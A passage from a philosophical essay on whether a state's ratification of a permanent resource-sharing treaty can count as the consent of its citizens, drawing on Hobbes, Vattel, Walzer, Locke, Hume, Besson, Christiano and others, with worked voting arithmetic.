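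The consent cases are narrower than this article's wording. In Western Sahara and Chagos, an outside power had taken control of a territory or divided it before its people could choose their status. The ICJ's 2024 opinion on the Palestinian territories was similarly limited, calling self-determination a peremptory norm in cases of foreign occupation. By contrast, citizens of an ordinary dictatorship have an internationally recognised state and a ruler who is one of their own nationals. No court has required the EU to obtain the consent of the Egyptian or Vietnamese people, separately from that of their governments, before concluding a trade agreement.

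Apartheid South Africa came closest to an exception. In 1974 the General Assembly barred its delegation from taking part, after years of rejecting its credentials because the white minority government did not represent the majority. Even then South Africa remained a UN member, and its treaties stayed in force.

Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs and to vote in genuine periodic elections. A state party that holds no such elections violates the covenant, but its ratifications of other treaties remain valid, whatever the moral objections to consent by dictatorships.

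## Is a state's consent like a person's consent?

Treaty law lets one official's signature bind millions of people. Lawyers and philosophers have often justified this by comparing states with persons. When a woman freely signs a contract she has to keep it, and a country, on this view, has to keep its treaties for the same reason. This is one form of the domestic analogy, which means reasoning about states in the world as if they were individual persons within a society. Applied to consent, the argument has three steps:

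1. A person's free consent binds that person.
2. States stand to one another as persons do.
3. So a state's free consent binds the state, and with it everyone in it.

Steps 1 and 2 establish at most that a state's consent binds the state. The last few words of step 3 add a new claim, because a few officials consent and a whole population has to live with the result, whereas in step 1 the person who consents is also the one who has to perform. This claim needs a further premise about how a state relates to its own members, which step 2 doesn't provide because it concerns only how states relate to each other.

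State consent can stand in for individual consent only if every member of every state has authorised that state to act for them. A state's right to rule its members would not be enough, since it can have that right without their authorisation.

Taken literally, the analogy even suggests that a state cannot consent for its citizens. In most legal systems, two people cannot make a contract that imposes duties on a third. If a state is a person and its citizens are other persons, the citizens look like third parties to its treaties, which is how the EU's Court of Justice regarded the people of Western Sahara.

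### A contract and a treaty

Suppose Ana, a farmer, sells a neighbour half the water from her spring for the next thirty years. She loses the water and gets the money. She could have refused, leaving the neighbour to make a better offer or go without. If the deal turns out badly, she has only herself to blame, unless the neighbour lied to her or threatened her.

Suppose a country of ten million people agrees by treaty to leave half of a river's water to the country downstream, permanently, for $1 billion a year. The loss of irrigation costs 200,000 farmers $3,000 a year each, a total of $600 million. The country as a whole gains $400 million a year, so its government can reasonably call the treaty a good bargain. But if it spends the money on a tax cut of $100 per person, each of those farmers is $2,900 a year worse off.

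Ana bears the loss and receives the payment herself, so she can judge whether the payment makes up for the loss. No one experiences the country's net gain of $400 million. John Rawls similarly objected that utilitarianism treats a society's gains and losses as if they belonged to a single person.

The government could use $600 million of the payment to compensate the farmers in full and still have $400 million left, but the farmers still could not have refused. Ministers could have, and perhaps members of parliament, but few of them depend on that river for irrigation. A fully compensated farmer is like someone whose house the state has bought by compulsory purchase at a fair price. She did not agree to sell, though she may have no complaint about the money.

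The two agreements also differ in how long they last and whom they bind. Ana's contract runs out after thirty years. Even if she had sold the water permanently, her children would inherit a farm with less water but would not personally owe the neighbour anything. The treaty binds a state whose members gradually die and are replaced. After a century the country would still owe the water, though no one who had any influence over the decision would be alive.

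### How states came to count as persons

According to Suganami's doctoral thesis, *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945* (1985), the earliest writers on the law of nations did not need an analogy between states and persons, because they thought one natural law governed kings and commoners alike. When one king made a promise to another, the ordinary duty to keep promises applied to him directly, as a human being. In Suganami's account, the analogy entered the theory when writers began to picture sovereigns or sovereign states as living in a "state of nature", with no society or government above them.

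Thomas Hobbes gave the most famous description of that condition in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people without a government would be in a state of war, each with reason to fear the others, and that they would escape it by setting up a sovereign. To show that such a condition was possible, he pointed to kings, who face each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries.

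Hobbes did not argue that kings, like individuals, need a sovereign above them. He thought that rivalry between rulers protects the industry of their subjects, and so does not bring about "that misery, which accompanies the liberty of particular men". A farmer whose king distrusts the neighbouring king can still plant, harvest and sell, but a farmer with no government can't count on keeping the crop. Suganami notes that Frederick Schuman, a twentieth-century critic of the system of sovereign states, replaced the sentence about industry with an ellipsis when he quoted this passage. The cut makes Hobbes seem to have thought that states and persons were in the same predicament, when he was comparing how the two conditions affect human beings and finding the one between states easier to live with.

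Hobbes also explained how millions of people could have a single will. He argued that a crowd becomes one person when one man or one assembly represents it and each member has authorised whatever that representative does. Step 3 depends on this premise, because if every subject is the author of the sovereign's acts, then every subject has agreed to the treaty through the sovereign. But Hobbes held that promises made out of fear are valid, so a conquered people who submit to save their lives have authorised their conqueror. On that understanding, the share treaty could have a mandate from everyone under any established government, and the word "mandate" would no longer distinguish agreement from surrender.

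The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel developed the comparison into a theory of international law in *The Law of Nations* (1758), which diplomats used as a handbook for generations. Vattel argued that a nation becomes a moral person, with an understanding and a will of its own, because its members deliberate and decide together. In his view, nations live together as free persons do in the state of nature, and are therefore equal by right. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", he wrote, and a small republic is as sovereign as a powerful kingdom. The modern rule that Tuvalu and India each have one vote at a treaty conference comes from this idea.

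Vattel derived the nation's will from an act of association by which each citizen submits to the authority of the whole body in matters of common welfare. Like Hobbes, he thought a nation's consent carries its citizens' consent because of an earlier act by the citizens, but almost no one alive has performed such an act.

### Designing world order and attributing a will

Writers use the domestic analogy for two purposes. Some want to organise the world like a state, and argue that if people need courts, police and legislatures to live in peace, states must need them too. Others treat a government's decisions as the will of a person who can promise, consent and refuse. Only the second use bears directly on ratification.

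The first has had more attention. In the eighteenth century the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a union of European rulers along Hobbes's lines. Immanuel Kant argued that states should leave the state of nature as individuals had, though he came to favour a permanent congress of states rather than a world state. In the nineteenth century James Lorimer, a law professor in Edinburgh, drew up a plan for an international government with a legislature, courts and an executive.

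The English theorist Hedley Bull was the best-known critic of such plans. Suganami sets out Bull's four reasons why anarchy among states is easier to tolerate than anarchy among individuals. States do not spend so much energy on security that their members live like brutes. They are free of many of the dangers that threaten a lone individual. They are also unequal in strength, whereas in Hobbes's state of nature even the weakest man has a fair chance of killing the strongest. Finally, states, unlike individuals, can largely support themselves without cooperating.

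Suganami finds a confusion in this list. Bull's first reason concerns how life goes for human beings, but the other three compare the "life" of a state with the life of a person. Words such as "vulnerable" and "self-sufficient" mean different things when applied to a state and to a person. For example, a famine can kill a quarter of a country's people and leave the state legally intact. Suganami suggests that Bull may really mean that these words do not apply to states in the sense they apply to people.

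The argument from consent involves a similar change of subject, from the consent of a state, which is a declaration by its officials, to the consent of people, which is something each of them did. Suganami's example of unemployment shows why this matters for a treaty on resources. One can say metaphorically that states enjoy an orderly social life with one another, but it is absurd to call a state employed or unemployed. An international agency that created jobs would help men and women in separate states. Similarly, states would be the parties to the share treaty, but only individuals could be better or worse fed as a result.

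A writer can reject the first use of the analogy and still accept the second. Suganami counts Vattel among the opponents of the domestic analogy because Vattel thought that independent states had no pressing need to form a larger commonwealth. Yet few writers did more to establish the idea that a nation has a will. Bull's defence of a world without a government also relies on states making and keeping agreements.

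The second use has influenced treaty law. In *Private Law Sources and Analogies of International Law* (1927), the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht traced many rules about states to domestic rules about private persons. But private law did not recognise a contract that one party had forced on the other, whereas international law upheld treaties imposed by a victorious army. Lauterpacht called this gap a "missing link" and wanted the law to require free will for treaties as it did for contracts. The Vienna Convention later did this in part, by voiding treaties procured by the illegal use of force.

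The analogy did some good here as a source of rules between states, since it gave weak countries an argument against strong ones. It could not do the same for people inside a country, because Lauterpacht's remedy protects only the will their government expresses.

### Walzer's defence of the state

The most persuasive modern defence of treating states somewhat like persons is Michael Walzer's, which does not claim that states have minds. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer, an American political theorist, argued that states have rights against invasion. Four critics, including Charles Beitz and David Luban, replied that he was putting the rights of states above those of individuals. Walzer answered in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) that he was really concerned with the political community that usually underlies a state.

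Members of such a community share a common life, which they have inherited and continue to change. Walzer borrows Edmund Burke's phrase about a contract among the living, the dead and the unborn, but adds that "contract" is a metaphor and that no meeting ever ratified it. People have a right to live under institutions they have worked out among themselves. Foreigners who overthrow a government, even a bad one, take that process away from the people.

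Walzer imagines an Algeria ruled by a repressive religious and military regime that has deep roots in the country's history. Sweden has a chemical that, if added to the water supply, would painlessly turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. They would lose their old political and religious culture and not miss it. Walzer assumes that his readers prefer social democracy, but he is certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical. The Algerians' religion and politics are valuable to them, even though no Algerian chose either from a full range of options.

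Walzer argues that outsiders rarely know enough to judge how well a government suits its people, so they should presume a certain "fit" between the two and treat the state as legitimate. The presumption does not apply in three kinds of case: when a nation within the state is fighting to break away, when another foreign power has already intervened in a civil war, and when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of its own people. Otherwise foreign officials must act as if the government were legitimate, even where its own citizens would be justified in overthrowing it.

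This is a reason for the law to disregard how rulers came to power, and a treaty partner might well do the same. A Swedish diplomat negotiating the share treaty with Walzer's Algeria should not start by deciding whether its government deserves to exist. Likewise, the other parties should not invade a country that refuses to join.

But the argument protects a people from outsiders, while the share treaty needs a link between the people and their own government. Walzer explicitly says that no mutually binding contract exists between citizens and government. He sees the government as merely the citizens' instrument, which may turn against them. When he says that foreigners must act as if a tyranny were legitimate, he does not mean that it is, or that its subjects have agreed to anything it does. This presumption can settle whom to negotiate with, but it cannot establish that eight billion people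 have authorised a treaty.

Walzer's view is also hard to reconcile with a treaty that no one can leave. He values the continuing process by which a people argues over its institutions and changes them, and he says that no generation ever completes it. A permanent division of resources would remove one of the largest questions from that process in every country at once. Respect for self-determination gives a community a strong claim to refuse such a treaty, and to change its mind later, but it gives a government a much weaker claim to accept one on behalf of all later generations. This goes beyond Walzer's own argument, which was about military intervention and left room for diplomatic and economic pressure.

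### Does a state have a freedom of its own?

Beitz rejects the comparison between states and persons, as Song explains in *Subjectivist Cosmopolitanism and the Morality of Intervention* (2010). Beitz argues that we respect a person's choices because persons matter in themselves and because it is good for them to run their own lives. States can think, will and act only through people, and they lack the features that make a person's autonomy worth respecting. On his view, interfering with a state can be wrong only because of what it does to the individuals there.

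Luban reaches a similar conclusion from human rights. According to a summary by the Social Science Library, he holds that the rights of states derive from those of human beings, and that countries owe a duty of non-intervention only to legitimate states. He also thinks there can be clear evidence that a state lacks its members' consent. He would treat aggression as a crime against citizens instead of a state. Walzer objects that this licenses too many wars, since most governments in history have been oppressive by democratic standards. That is a serious objection to invading countries. It has much less force against Luban's view of where the rights of states come from, which is the view that matters for ratification, since someone can oppose every humanitarian war and still deny that a dictator's signature expresses his subjects' will.

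The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a related argument in *Are Sovereigns Entitled to the Benefit of the International Rule of Law?* (2011). In Waldron's view, a state exists for the sake of the people it serves and holds its freedom of action in trust, so its position in international law is closer to a public official's than to a private citizen's. He therefore rejects the claim, often made by governments, that international law should protect a state's freedom in the same way that the rule of law protects an individual's.

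A trustee's signature differs from an owner's. An owner may give her money away on a whim, but a trustee managing money for a child must act in the child's interest and within the terms of the trust. The trustee may sell shares or sign a lease, and the child will have to live with the consequences without having agreed to them. If states are trustees, ratification can commit a country's resources, and people can also ask whether the government acted faithfully, a question that makes little sense about someone disposing of her own property. A good trustee might well sign the share treaty, but her reason would be that it protects the beneficiaries, not that they consented to it.

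No authority has any business giving individuals orders about matters that affect only themselves, such as their taste in food. Scherz concludes in *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* that states have a similar sphere, in which they could insist that no international rule applies to them without their consent. But this sphere is very small, because almost anything a state decides affects its own citizens or people elsewhere. The analogy between state and individual consent thus fails, since a state's refusal lacks the protection that a person's refusal has in private matters, and its agreement lacks the authority that a person's agreement has over her own affairs.

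Song accepts that a state's claims derive from individuals, but thinks Beitz goes too far in making legitimacy depend only on whether a state meets the standards of justice. Beitz's test is whether rational persons subject to the state would consent to it. Song objects that this leaves out what the state's actual people think. A mother may have the right to make her child take piano lessons, but someone else's mother does not, even if the lessons are just as good. He borrows Rawls's example of Kazanistan, an imaginary Islamic country that does not separate religion and state and lacks some liberal rights, but tolerates other faiths and has its people's broad support. Reforming it from outside would impose on the whole population, not just its rulers.

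Song's argument takes account of living people's attitudes, which the analogy and Beitz's test both leave out. For the share treaty, evidence that a population supports its government would count for more than a bare presumption of fit. But Song does not claim that the citizens of Kazanistan have consented to be governed, and supporting a country's institutions is much less than agreeing to a particular treaty. Even when support is widespread, some people do not share it.

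### Is a state a voluntary association?

A defender of the analogy may drop the idea that a state has a mind and describe it instead as a group of people who have joined together for common purposes. The state's consent would then count as its members' consent because they chose to belong, just as a member of a tennis club has in effect agreed to the fees its committee sets. This would supply the premise missing from step 3 and make a state's freedom an extension of its citizens' freedom. Beitz takes this version most seriously, and his objections to it, as Song reports them, seem decisive.

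Most people are citizens because of where or to whom they were born. They never applied, and nobody offered them an alternative, so a state cannot justify the obligations it places on them by saying that they chose to join.

Borders make the difficulty worse, because people do not choose, even as a group, which association they are born into. Wars and colonial offices drew many borders. Someone born in 1910 in the town now called Uzhhorod could have lived successively in Austria-Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, the Soviet Union and Ukraine without moving. It would be strange to say that this person joined all five associations and agreed to their treaties.

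Consent counts morally only when a person gives it freely and with adequate information. Song compares staying in a country because leaving would mean giving up too much with handing one's wallet to an armed thief. An emigrant may lose a job, a language, a pension and the company of her family. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but does not oblige any other country to let them in. Even people who choose a new nationality may not have consented to it in this sense if they were fleeing something worse. For these reasons the philosopher A. John Simmons concludes that virtually no existing state is legitimate.

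Beitz does not go as far as Simmons. Most people think a decent government may sometimes enforce a law against someone who did not agree to it. If they are right, something other than consent must justify its power, and Beitz turns to justice for this. Whatever justifies that power in place of consent will have to justify treaties too, but it will not amount to a mandate for them.

Some states arguably come close to being voluntary associations, but few people have joined their state by choice. Swiss citizens vote several times a year, and an adult who chose Swiss nationality while keeping the right to return home has given something much like consent to how Switzerland makes decisions. A claim about every human being also has to hold for people who made no such choice. Voluntary associations must also let members resign, and under a universal treaty, dissenters have no country outside it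 to join.

### Consent that matters for democratic reasons

The international lawyer Samantha Besson argues that a state's consent can have moral weight even if a state is neither a large person nor a club. In *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016), she argues that state consent is not a larger version of individual consent and is not what gives international law its authority. In her view, it matters when the state is democratic, because its citizens have taken part as equals in forming the position that their government expresses.

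On this view, a state's consent is one stage in a procedure by which people who disagree make decisions together. Individual consent is different, since Ana may refuse to sell her water for a bad reason or for none, and she owes nobody an explanation. A parliament's decision to accept or refuse a treaty deserves respect because it came from elections and public argument among the people who would have to live under the treaty.

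If state consent matters for democratic reasons, as Besson holds, it can matter more or less depending on how far citizens shaped the decision. A ratification that followed an election fought over the treaty would carry more weight than one that a minister signed while parliament was away. Ratification by a government that allows no elections would carry little or no democratic weight, though it might have other merits. The analogy with a person obscures these differences, because if a state were a person, its consent would be either free or not, and every free consent would count equally, whatever the state's size.

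Besson's account also sets a lower standard for state consent than the claim of a universal mandate requires. Citizens who lost the vote took part in the decision without agreeing to its result. Democratic procedure may give them good reason to accept that result, and on many subjects no one should ask for more, but it does not show that they consented. Whether they still authorised their government to decide for them depends on which powers voters give the people they elect, and on whether those powers include making a permanent treaty about humanity's resources.

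## How much of a citizen's consent does an elected government carry?

Elected governments have the strongest claim to act with their citizens' authorisation. If people who vote in free elections have not authorised their government to set humanity's share of the world's resources, people whose rulers never faced an election are unlikely to have done so.

Few people choose their state, so writers who think government rests on consent have looked for it in things people do anyway, such as living in a country and voting.

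### Consent by residence

John Locke (1689), in *Second Treatise of Government*, described political society as beginning with a unanimous agreement to join. By joining, each person agrees to be bound by majority decisions, including those they voted against. Locke thought it hopeless to require everyone's consent to each decision, because illness and business would keep some people away from the assembly and the rest would disagree. A community with that rule would not last beyond its first day.

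On this view, someone who joined a community whose majority approved the share treaty cannot complain that she never agreed to it. Her parents cannot have joined for her, since Locke insisted that a father's promises do not bind his son, who is "born a subject of no country or government" and chooses for himself when he grows up.

Few people ever make that choice in words, so Locke added tacit consent. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads has tacitly agreed to obey its laws. But this consent lasts only as long as the person owns or uses the land, and it does not make her a member of the society. Locke compared her to someone who stays with another family for a time and follows the rules of the house. Such a guest has not authorised her hosts to sell her belongings. Likewise, on Locke's own terms, a tacit consenter has not joined the body whose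 majority may decide for her.

David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that residence is not consent. He held that a person can consent tacitly only if she thinks the matter depends on her choice, and that most people believe they owe allegiance because of where they were born. Hume also gave the classic version of the objection that few people can really leave their country. Saying that they consent by staying, he wrote, is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea.

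Another of Hume's examples matters more for comparing governments. In it, a usurper drives out the lawful king and keeps such strict discipline in his garrisons that no one rebels for ten years. If living quietly under a ruler is consent, the usurper's subjects have consented to him just as much as they ever did to the king. Residence therefore cannot explain why an elected government has a better claim than any other kind.

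Hume called consent the best foundation a government can have, but thought that governments had very seldom rested on it. He still believed that people had a duty to obey, because society could not survive without authority.

Simmons restates the case against treating residence as consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He accepts that silence can sometimes be consent. If the chairman of a board proposes to cancel next week's meeting and asks for objections, the members who say nothing have agreed. They know that he is asking for their agreement, they have time to object and know when that time ends, and objecting is easy and does them little harm. No official asks residents for their consent or sets a deadline for objecting, and their only recognised way to object is to emigrate.

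### Consent by voting

Voting looks more like consent than residence does, because it is a deliberate act on a known day. Locke also allowed representatives to consent on others' behalf. Hume cites Locke for the principle that a government may not take any part of a man's property without his consent or that of his representatives. A parliament that approved the share treaty might claim to give this kind of consent.

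However, voters choose who will govern, and they cannot choose to have no government. Simmons illustrates this with condemned prisoners who are allowed to choose between a firing squad and a lethal injection. If they all vote for the firing squad, they have not consented to their execution. Elections are far more benign but have the same structure. Someone who thinks her country's whole constitution unjust may still vote to keep out the worse candidate.

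Consent also normally changes the position of the person who gives it. A woman who signs a lease owes rent that she would not owe if she had refused. Voting has no such effect, because people who stay at home, spoil their papers or vote for the losing party have to obey the same laws as the winners' supporters. If voting were consent, governments would have to exempt non-voters from those laws, and none does.

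Votes show preferences among the candidates, and many voters also think an election is the right way to settle disagreements. A man who campaigns for the share treaty and votes for a party because it has promised to ratify has clearly endorsed the decision, and the government can fairly claim a mandate from him. Most votes are harder to interpret, because a party offers a bundle of policies, and a voter who wants its housing plan may only be putting up with its support for the treaty.

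Even people who are willing to leave decisions to a government do so for only a few years at a time. An owner who authorises an agent to let her house for five years has not authorised him to sell it. Elected governments make many decisions that outlast them, but their successors can usually repeal a law, or withdraw from a treaty that permits withdrawal. A treaty without an exit is more like the sale of the house. Locke thought that people who join a society give up only the power "necessary to the ends for which they unite". Winning an election does not show that those ends include a permanent division of the world's resources, so that would need a separate argument.

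### One country's arithmetic

Suppose, though, that a vote for the winning party counts as consent to whatever the new government does. Take a democracy of 40 million people, 75% of them adults, where turnout is 65% and the winning party gets 45% of the vote.

| Group | People | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 10.0 million | 25% |
| Adults who did not vote | 10.5 million | 26% |
| Adults who voted for other parties | 10.7 million | 27% |
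| Adults who voted for the governing party | 8.8 million | 22% |

The last figure is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.45, or 21.9%. This country is not unusual. In 2024 the Labour Party won a large majority in the British parliament with the votes of roughly a fifth of registered voters (about 34% of the vote on a turnout of about 60%).

Hume wrote that after the English revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people settled the succession to the throne for nearly ten million. He also estimated that in ancient Athens, counting women, slaves and foreigners, less than a tenth of those who had to obey a law had voted for it. The share is much higher in modern elections, but even if every adult in the imaginary country voted for the same party, it would reach only 75%. The rest are children, and on Locke's view their parents cannot consent for them.

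The 22% also doesn't measure support for any particular treaty. Some of the government's voters may dislike the share treaty, while many of its opponents may favour it. A referendum would be better evidence. With 80% turnout and 60% of votes in favour, 36% of the population would have voted for the treaty.

A democrat will reply that these sums measure the wrong thing. People hold elections because they disagree and still need a common decision. If every decision required everyone's agreement, one person could block a change that all the others wanted, and would have more power than anyone else. Besson and Martí add that a veto helps organised minorities more than scattered ones, though the scattered ones need protection more. It also lets its holder defend a mere interest without persuading anyone.

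Majority rule gives each voter the same weight, including the 10.7 million who backed other parties. The 10.5 million who stayed at home could have had the same say, and children will get it when they grow up. Everyone who has a vote can help to remove the government at the next election. For a democrat, a government's decisions get their authority from this equal say over time, whether the winning party's supporters make up 22% of the population or 30%.

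Someone who demands each person's consent can accept all of this and still object that one citizen's agreement cannot make up for another's. On this view, raising the figure from 22% to 99% would not be enough, because some people would still not have agreed. Locke could answer that the outvoted minority agreed to majority rule when they joined the political community, but hardly any of them ever joined in the sense he required.

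A democrat can accept this. Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, takes the democratic side and describes consent as an unsuitable basis for the legitimacy of states. The arithmetic refutes the claim that every citizen agreed to the share treaty, but not the weaker claim that a fair procedure in each democracy approved it.

Supporters of democracy have a separate reason to worry about the treaty. Children cannot vote, and the answer to that objection was that they would have a say as adults. If no later government can leave the treaty, they will never have a say on this subject, however fair the election that produced the ratification.

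### Why a democrat might still rely on states

In a 2015 article, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano asks whether rich countries bargained fairly with poor ones when they set up the World Trade Organization (WTO). He begins from the premises that people matter more fundamentally than states and should have an equal voice in the institutions they share. He uses these premises to defend a modified form of state consent, though they might seem to support a world parliament.

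His main reason is that the state remains by far the most important means of holding large-scale political power directly accountable to people. International organisations have almost no direct accountability to ordinary people. Campaign groups help by spreading information and applying pressure, but states make the decisions. If people have a right to a say in international rules, for now they have to exercise it mainly through their own governments.

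Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, adds that states have built up connected systems of law, public services and democratic control over centuries. He sees the world as a division of labour in which each state looks after people's basic interests in its own area, badly in some places but better than any available substitute. Outside rules that clashed with these systems could harm the people who depend on them. He hopes for more centralised democratic institutions in the long run, but thinks trying to create a global federal state even in the next couple of hundred years would be self-defeating.

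Christiano also considers letting majorities decide international questions. If each state has one vote, people in small states have far more influence than people in large ones. Giving each person one vote causes a different problem, which he illustrates with China and Vietnam. China has about fourteen times Vietnam's population, so in a joint vote the Chinese could decide every question, including how Vietnam's institutions should change. Giving the two peoples equal total weight would make one Vietnamese vote count as much as about fourteen Chinese votes, and would put China's institutions at risk. If each country has to consent, its people can negotiate as a whole and fit the result into their own laws.

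This is a good argument for letting states refuse. It shows that, at least in ordinary cases, a treaty should not bind a country without its agreement. Christiano does not make the stronger claim that a country's agreement is the agreement of each person in it.

### Christiano's four modifications

State consent as it stands falls short of the ideal of an equal voice, so Christiano changes it in four ways. First, he requires consenting states to be highly representative of their people. Citizens then help make international law by influencing their government's position. One way they can do this is through parliamentary approval of treaties, where national law requires it.

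Christiano also accepts the technical committees that international rules depend on, which work with some independence from governments. He accepts them on the same terms as specialists within a democracy. They need not answer directly to voters, but they must pursue the aims of the states that set them up. Under the share treaty, for example, someone would have to estimate the world's resources each year. Voters could not do that themselves, but they could help decide what the estimates are for.

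The modification that interests Christiano most is fair negotiation. Force and fraud already invalidate a treaty, but he points out that a treaty free of both can still involve "the most appalling unfair advantage taking". He thinks a single bargain between two people is fair only if both have equal access to the understanding they need and an equal opportunity to refuse or leave. Applied to states, this would mean bargaining power in proportion to population and to what each has at stake. Christiano concedes that this cannot fully happen without a large redistribution of wealth. In the meantime he recommends open conferences, since rich countries do not like others to see them exploiting poor ones, and coalitions of poor countries that work somewhat like trade unions.

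The remaining modification limits the freedom to refuse. Christiano lists five aims that he considers morally mandatory for the international community:

- preserving international security
- protecting people from serious and widespread violations of human rights
- avoiding environmental catastrophe
- relieving severe global poverty
- establishing a decent system of trade

States can achieve these aims only by working together, so a state is not free to stay out the way a person is free not to join a club. It may refuse or leave a treaty that pursues one of these aims, but it has to give an explanation on which reasonable people could disagree. It might say that the treaty would not work, or that it would impose a crushing or severely unfair burden. It should also propose a feasible alternative.

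Christiano rules out three kinds of explanation for a state's refusal. An explanation is irrational if it goes against the vast majority of scientific opinion, as denial of human-caused climate change does. It is unscrupulous if it amounts to letting others bear the costs. It is self-defeating if the state insists on a different common standard when the existing one already serves everybody's aims, like drivers who decide to keep to the other side of the road. Other states may pressure a country that refuses on such grounds, and in some cases may coerce it. Christiano still wants to leave plenty of room for honest refusal, because nobody knows exactly how to end poverty or how to divide the costs of limiting climate change, and countries can learn from trying different methods.

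This last modification takes the theory a long way from consent. Suppose that 70% of a democracy's voters reject a climate treaty because they do not believe that people are warming the planet. On Christiano's account, other states may still press their government until it ratifies. The treaty might well be legitimate, and the pressure might be justified, but the ratification would not express the will of the people, since most of them voted against the treaty.

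### When the consenting states are all democracies

Buchanan and Keohane agree that consent means more when it comes from democracies, but they give three reasons why even democracies' consent cannot by itself make a global institution legitimate.

One reason is that weak states can hardly refuse. A small democracy that stays out of the WTO cannot take full part in the world economy, so its decision to join is not really voluntary. Christiano's requirement of fair negotiation addresses this problem, but he says governments can meet it only in part. The share treaty might put a small democracy in a similar position. If larger countries were going to divide the resources anyway, its parliament could vote unanimously to join, with full public support, only because staying out would be worse.

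Officials' discretion also dilutes the popular will. In any modern state, officials make many decisions that never come before voters or their representatives. Global institutions put officials even further from voters, since citizens elect a parliament, which supports a government, which appoints a delegate to a governing body, which supervises a permanent staff. Each step may be a genuine delegation, but Buchanan and Keohane argue that voters' influence becomes merely nominal somewhere along the chain. For example, officials under the share treaty might have to decide whether energy that digital minds collect in space belongs to "the world's resources". Their answer could matter more than the percentage that citizens had debated.

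Buchanan and Keohane's remaining objection is that democratic governments do not answer to foreigners. A government should serve the people who elect it, and people in other countries may suffer from its decisions without being able to vote it out. Democracies also tend to be richer and more powerful than other countries, so an institution that depends on their consent may serve their citizens at the expense of the world's poorest people.

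Álvarez (2016), in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, argues that Christiano's theory inherits this bias. When a parliament ratifies a treaty, part of its job is to check that the country's leader has not given too much away to foreigners. Its members depend on local voters, who may reward them for neglecting people elsewhere. Álvarez therefore thinks a democracy's consent should count for more the better it meets its duties to outsiders. He suggests adding a chamber to international bodies, made up of members who would not represent national interests.

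Christiano accepts that rich democracies have failed poor countries badly because they are biased towards their own citizens, but he denies that democracies have to behave this way. Americans protested against the Vietnam War partly out of concern for the Vietnamese, and some countries give more than 0.7% of national income, the international target for development aid. These examples show that voters can care about foreigners, but they are weak evidence that voters usually will, since only four or five countries have met the aid target in recent years.

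A universal treaty reduces this problem without removing it. The foreigners one government ignores are citizens of other states that have also joined, so in principle each has a government to speak for them. In practice, this helps only people whose government listens to them and is strong enough for other governments to take notice.

Buchanan and Keohane propose a strong presumption that a global institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. The presumption has exceptions. For example, a democracy fighting an unjust war could not discredit an institution that exists to restrain such wars merely by opposing it. Buchanan and Keohane also suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the founding treaty, which the share treaty does not provide for.

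### Participation in place of consent

Besson and Martí defend state consent on democratic grounds because it lets a small country resist a large one and so protects its citizens' voice. They also list six ways it falls short of democracy. The first two below concern people's control over their own governments, and the others concern equality between people in different states.

- At least half of the world's states are not democracies, even by modest standards, and their governments' consent leaves their citizens unrepresented.
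- Democratic governments often face little control at home over what they do abroad.
- States have equal rights of consent and very unequal populations. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion, so each Tuvaluan has about 140,000 times as much weight as each Indian.
- Powerful states can impose their views on weaker ones informally, whatever the formal rules.
- Where states vote, lasting blocs may form, and the peoples outside them lose again and again.
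- People who share an interest may be concentrated in a few states. Suppose two poor countries have a billion inhabitants each and eight rich countries have 100 million each. The poor countries contain 71% of the people and lose every vote by eight to two.

A treaty that binds only those who ratify it avoids some of this, because no bloc can force a state to join. But blocs still matter when a conference votes on the text. Outvoted states can then only accept the text or stay out, and staying out may leave them much worse off.

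Besson and Martí's remedy for international organisations would replace state consent with participation and majority rule for nearly all decisions. Each state would have an equal seat, voice and vote, but would have to accept the outcome if it lost. States would keep a right of refusal for joining an organisation, leaving it, and changing its fundamental obligations. A right of refusal exempts only the state that uses it, whereas a veto, such as that held by each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, lets one state stop everyone else from acting. Further corrections, such as voting weights that reflect population, would then have to deal with the remaining inequalities.

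Besson and Martí's main example is the World Health Organization (WHO). Its assembly can adopt a convention by a two-thirds majority, but each member can refuse to accept it. They think this gives states too much protection. They would let the assembly bind the minority, except on subjects that the constitution identifies as especially burdensome. A country that could not bear the result could still leave the organisation. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025, and its government says it left a year later, which deprived the WHO of its largest funder.

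The arrangement resembles Locke's political society, whose members join by free agreement and then decide by majority. It suits states better than Locke's version suits individuals, because states actually sign the founding document. They can also leave, whereas Locke thought that anyone who expressly consented to join a commonwealth belonged to it for life. But only the states have agreed to join, so their citizens' consent is still missing.

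Christiano would probably object to the majority votes. He wants each country to consent because a majority of states could impose rules that do not fit a country's laws and institutions. Besson and Martí can answer that the country accepted majority rule when it joined, that it can opt out of fundamental changes, and that it can leave. This answer is weaker when leaving is harder. A rich country with its own health agencies could realistically withdraw from the WHO. A small country that needs an organisation as much as it needs the WTO would have little protection left.

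Christiano gives states less freedom than Besson and Martí do to decide whether to join. He would let other states press a country into a treaty with a mandatory aim if the country has no acceptable reason for refusing. Besson and Martí say that membership should never be compulsory, because the most powerful states would use compulsion to impose organisations on everyone else. This is a serious worry for Christiano's proposal, because he leaves the community of states to judge which refusals are unreasonable, and powerful states are likely to dominate that judgement. The WHO's constitution has a milder rule, which requires a member that does not accept a convention to state its reasons but gives other members no right to coerce it if the reasons are poor.

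Both reforms can weaken the connection between a citizen's vote and her obligations. Besson and Martí would let an organisation adopt a rule that applies to her even if her government, with her support, voted against it. Christiano would let other states push her government into a treaty that she and most of her compatriots rejected. Either result might be fairer to the world as a whole than letting each country decide for itself, but neither rests on her authorisation.

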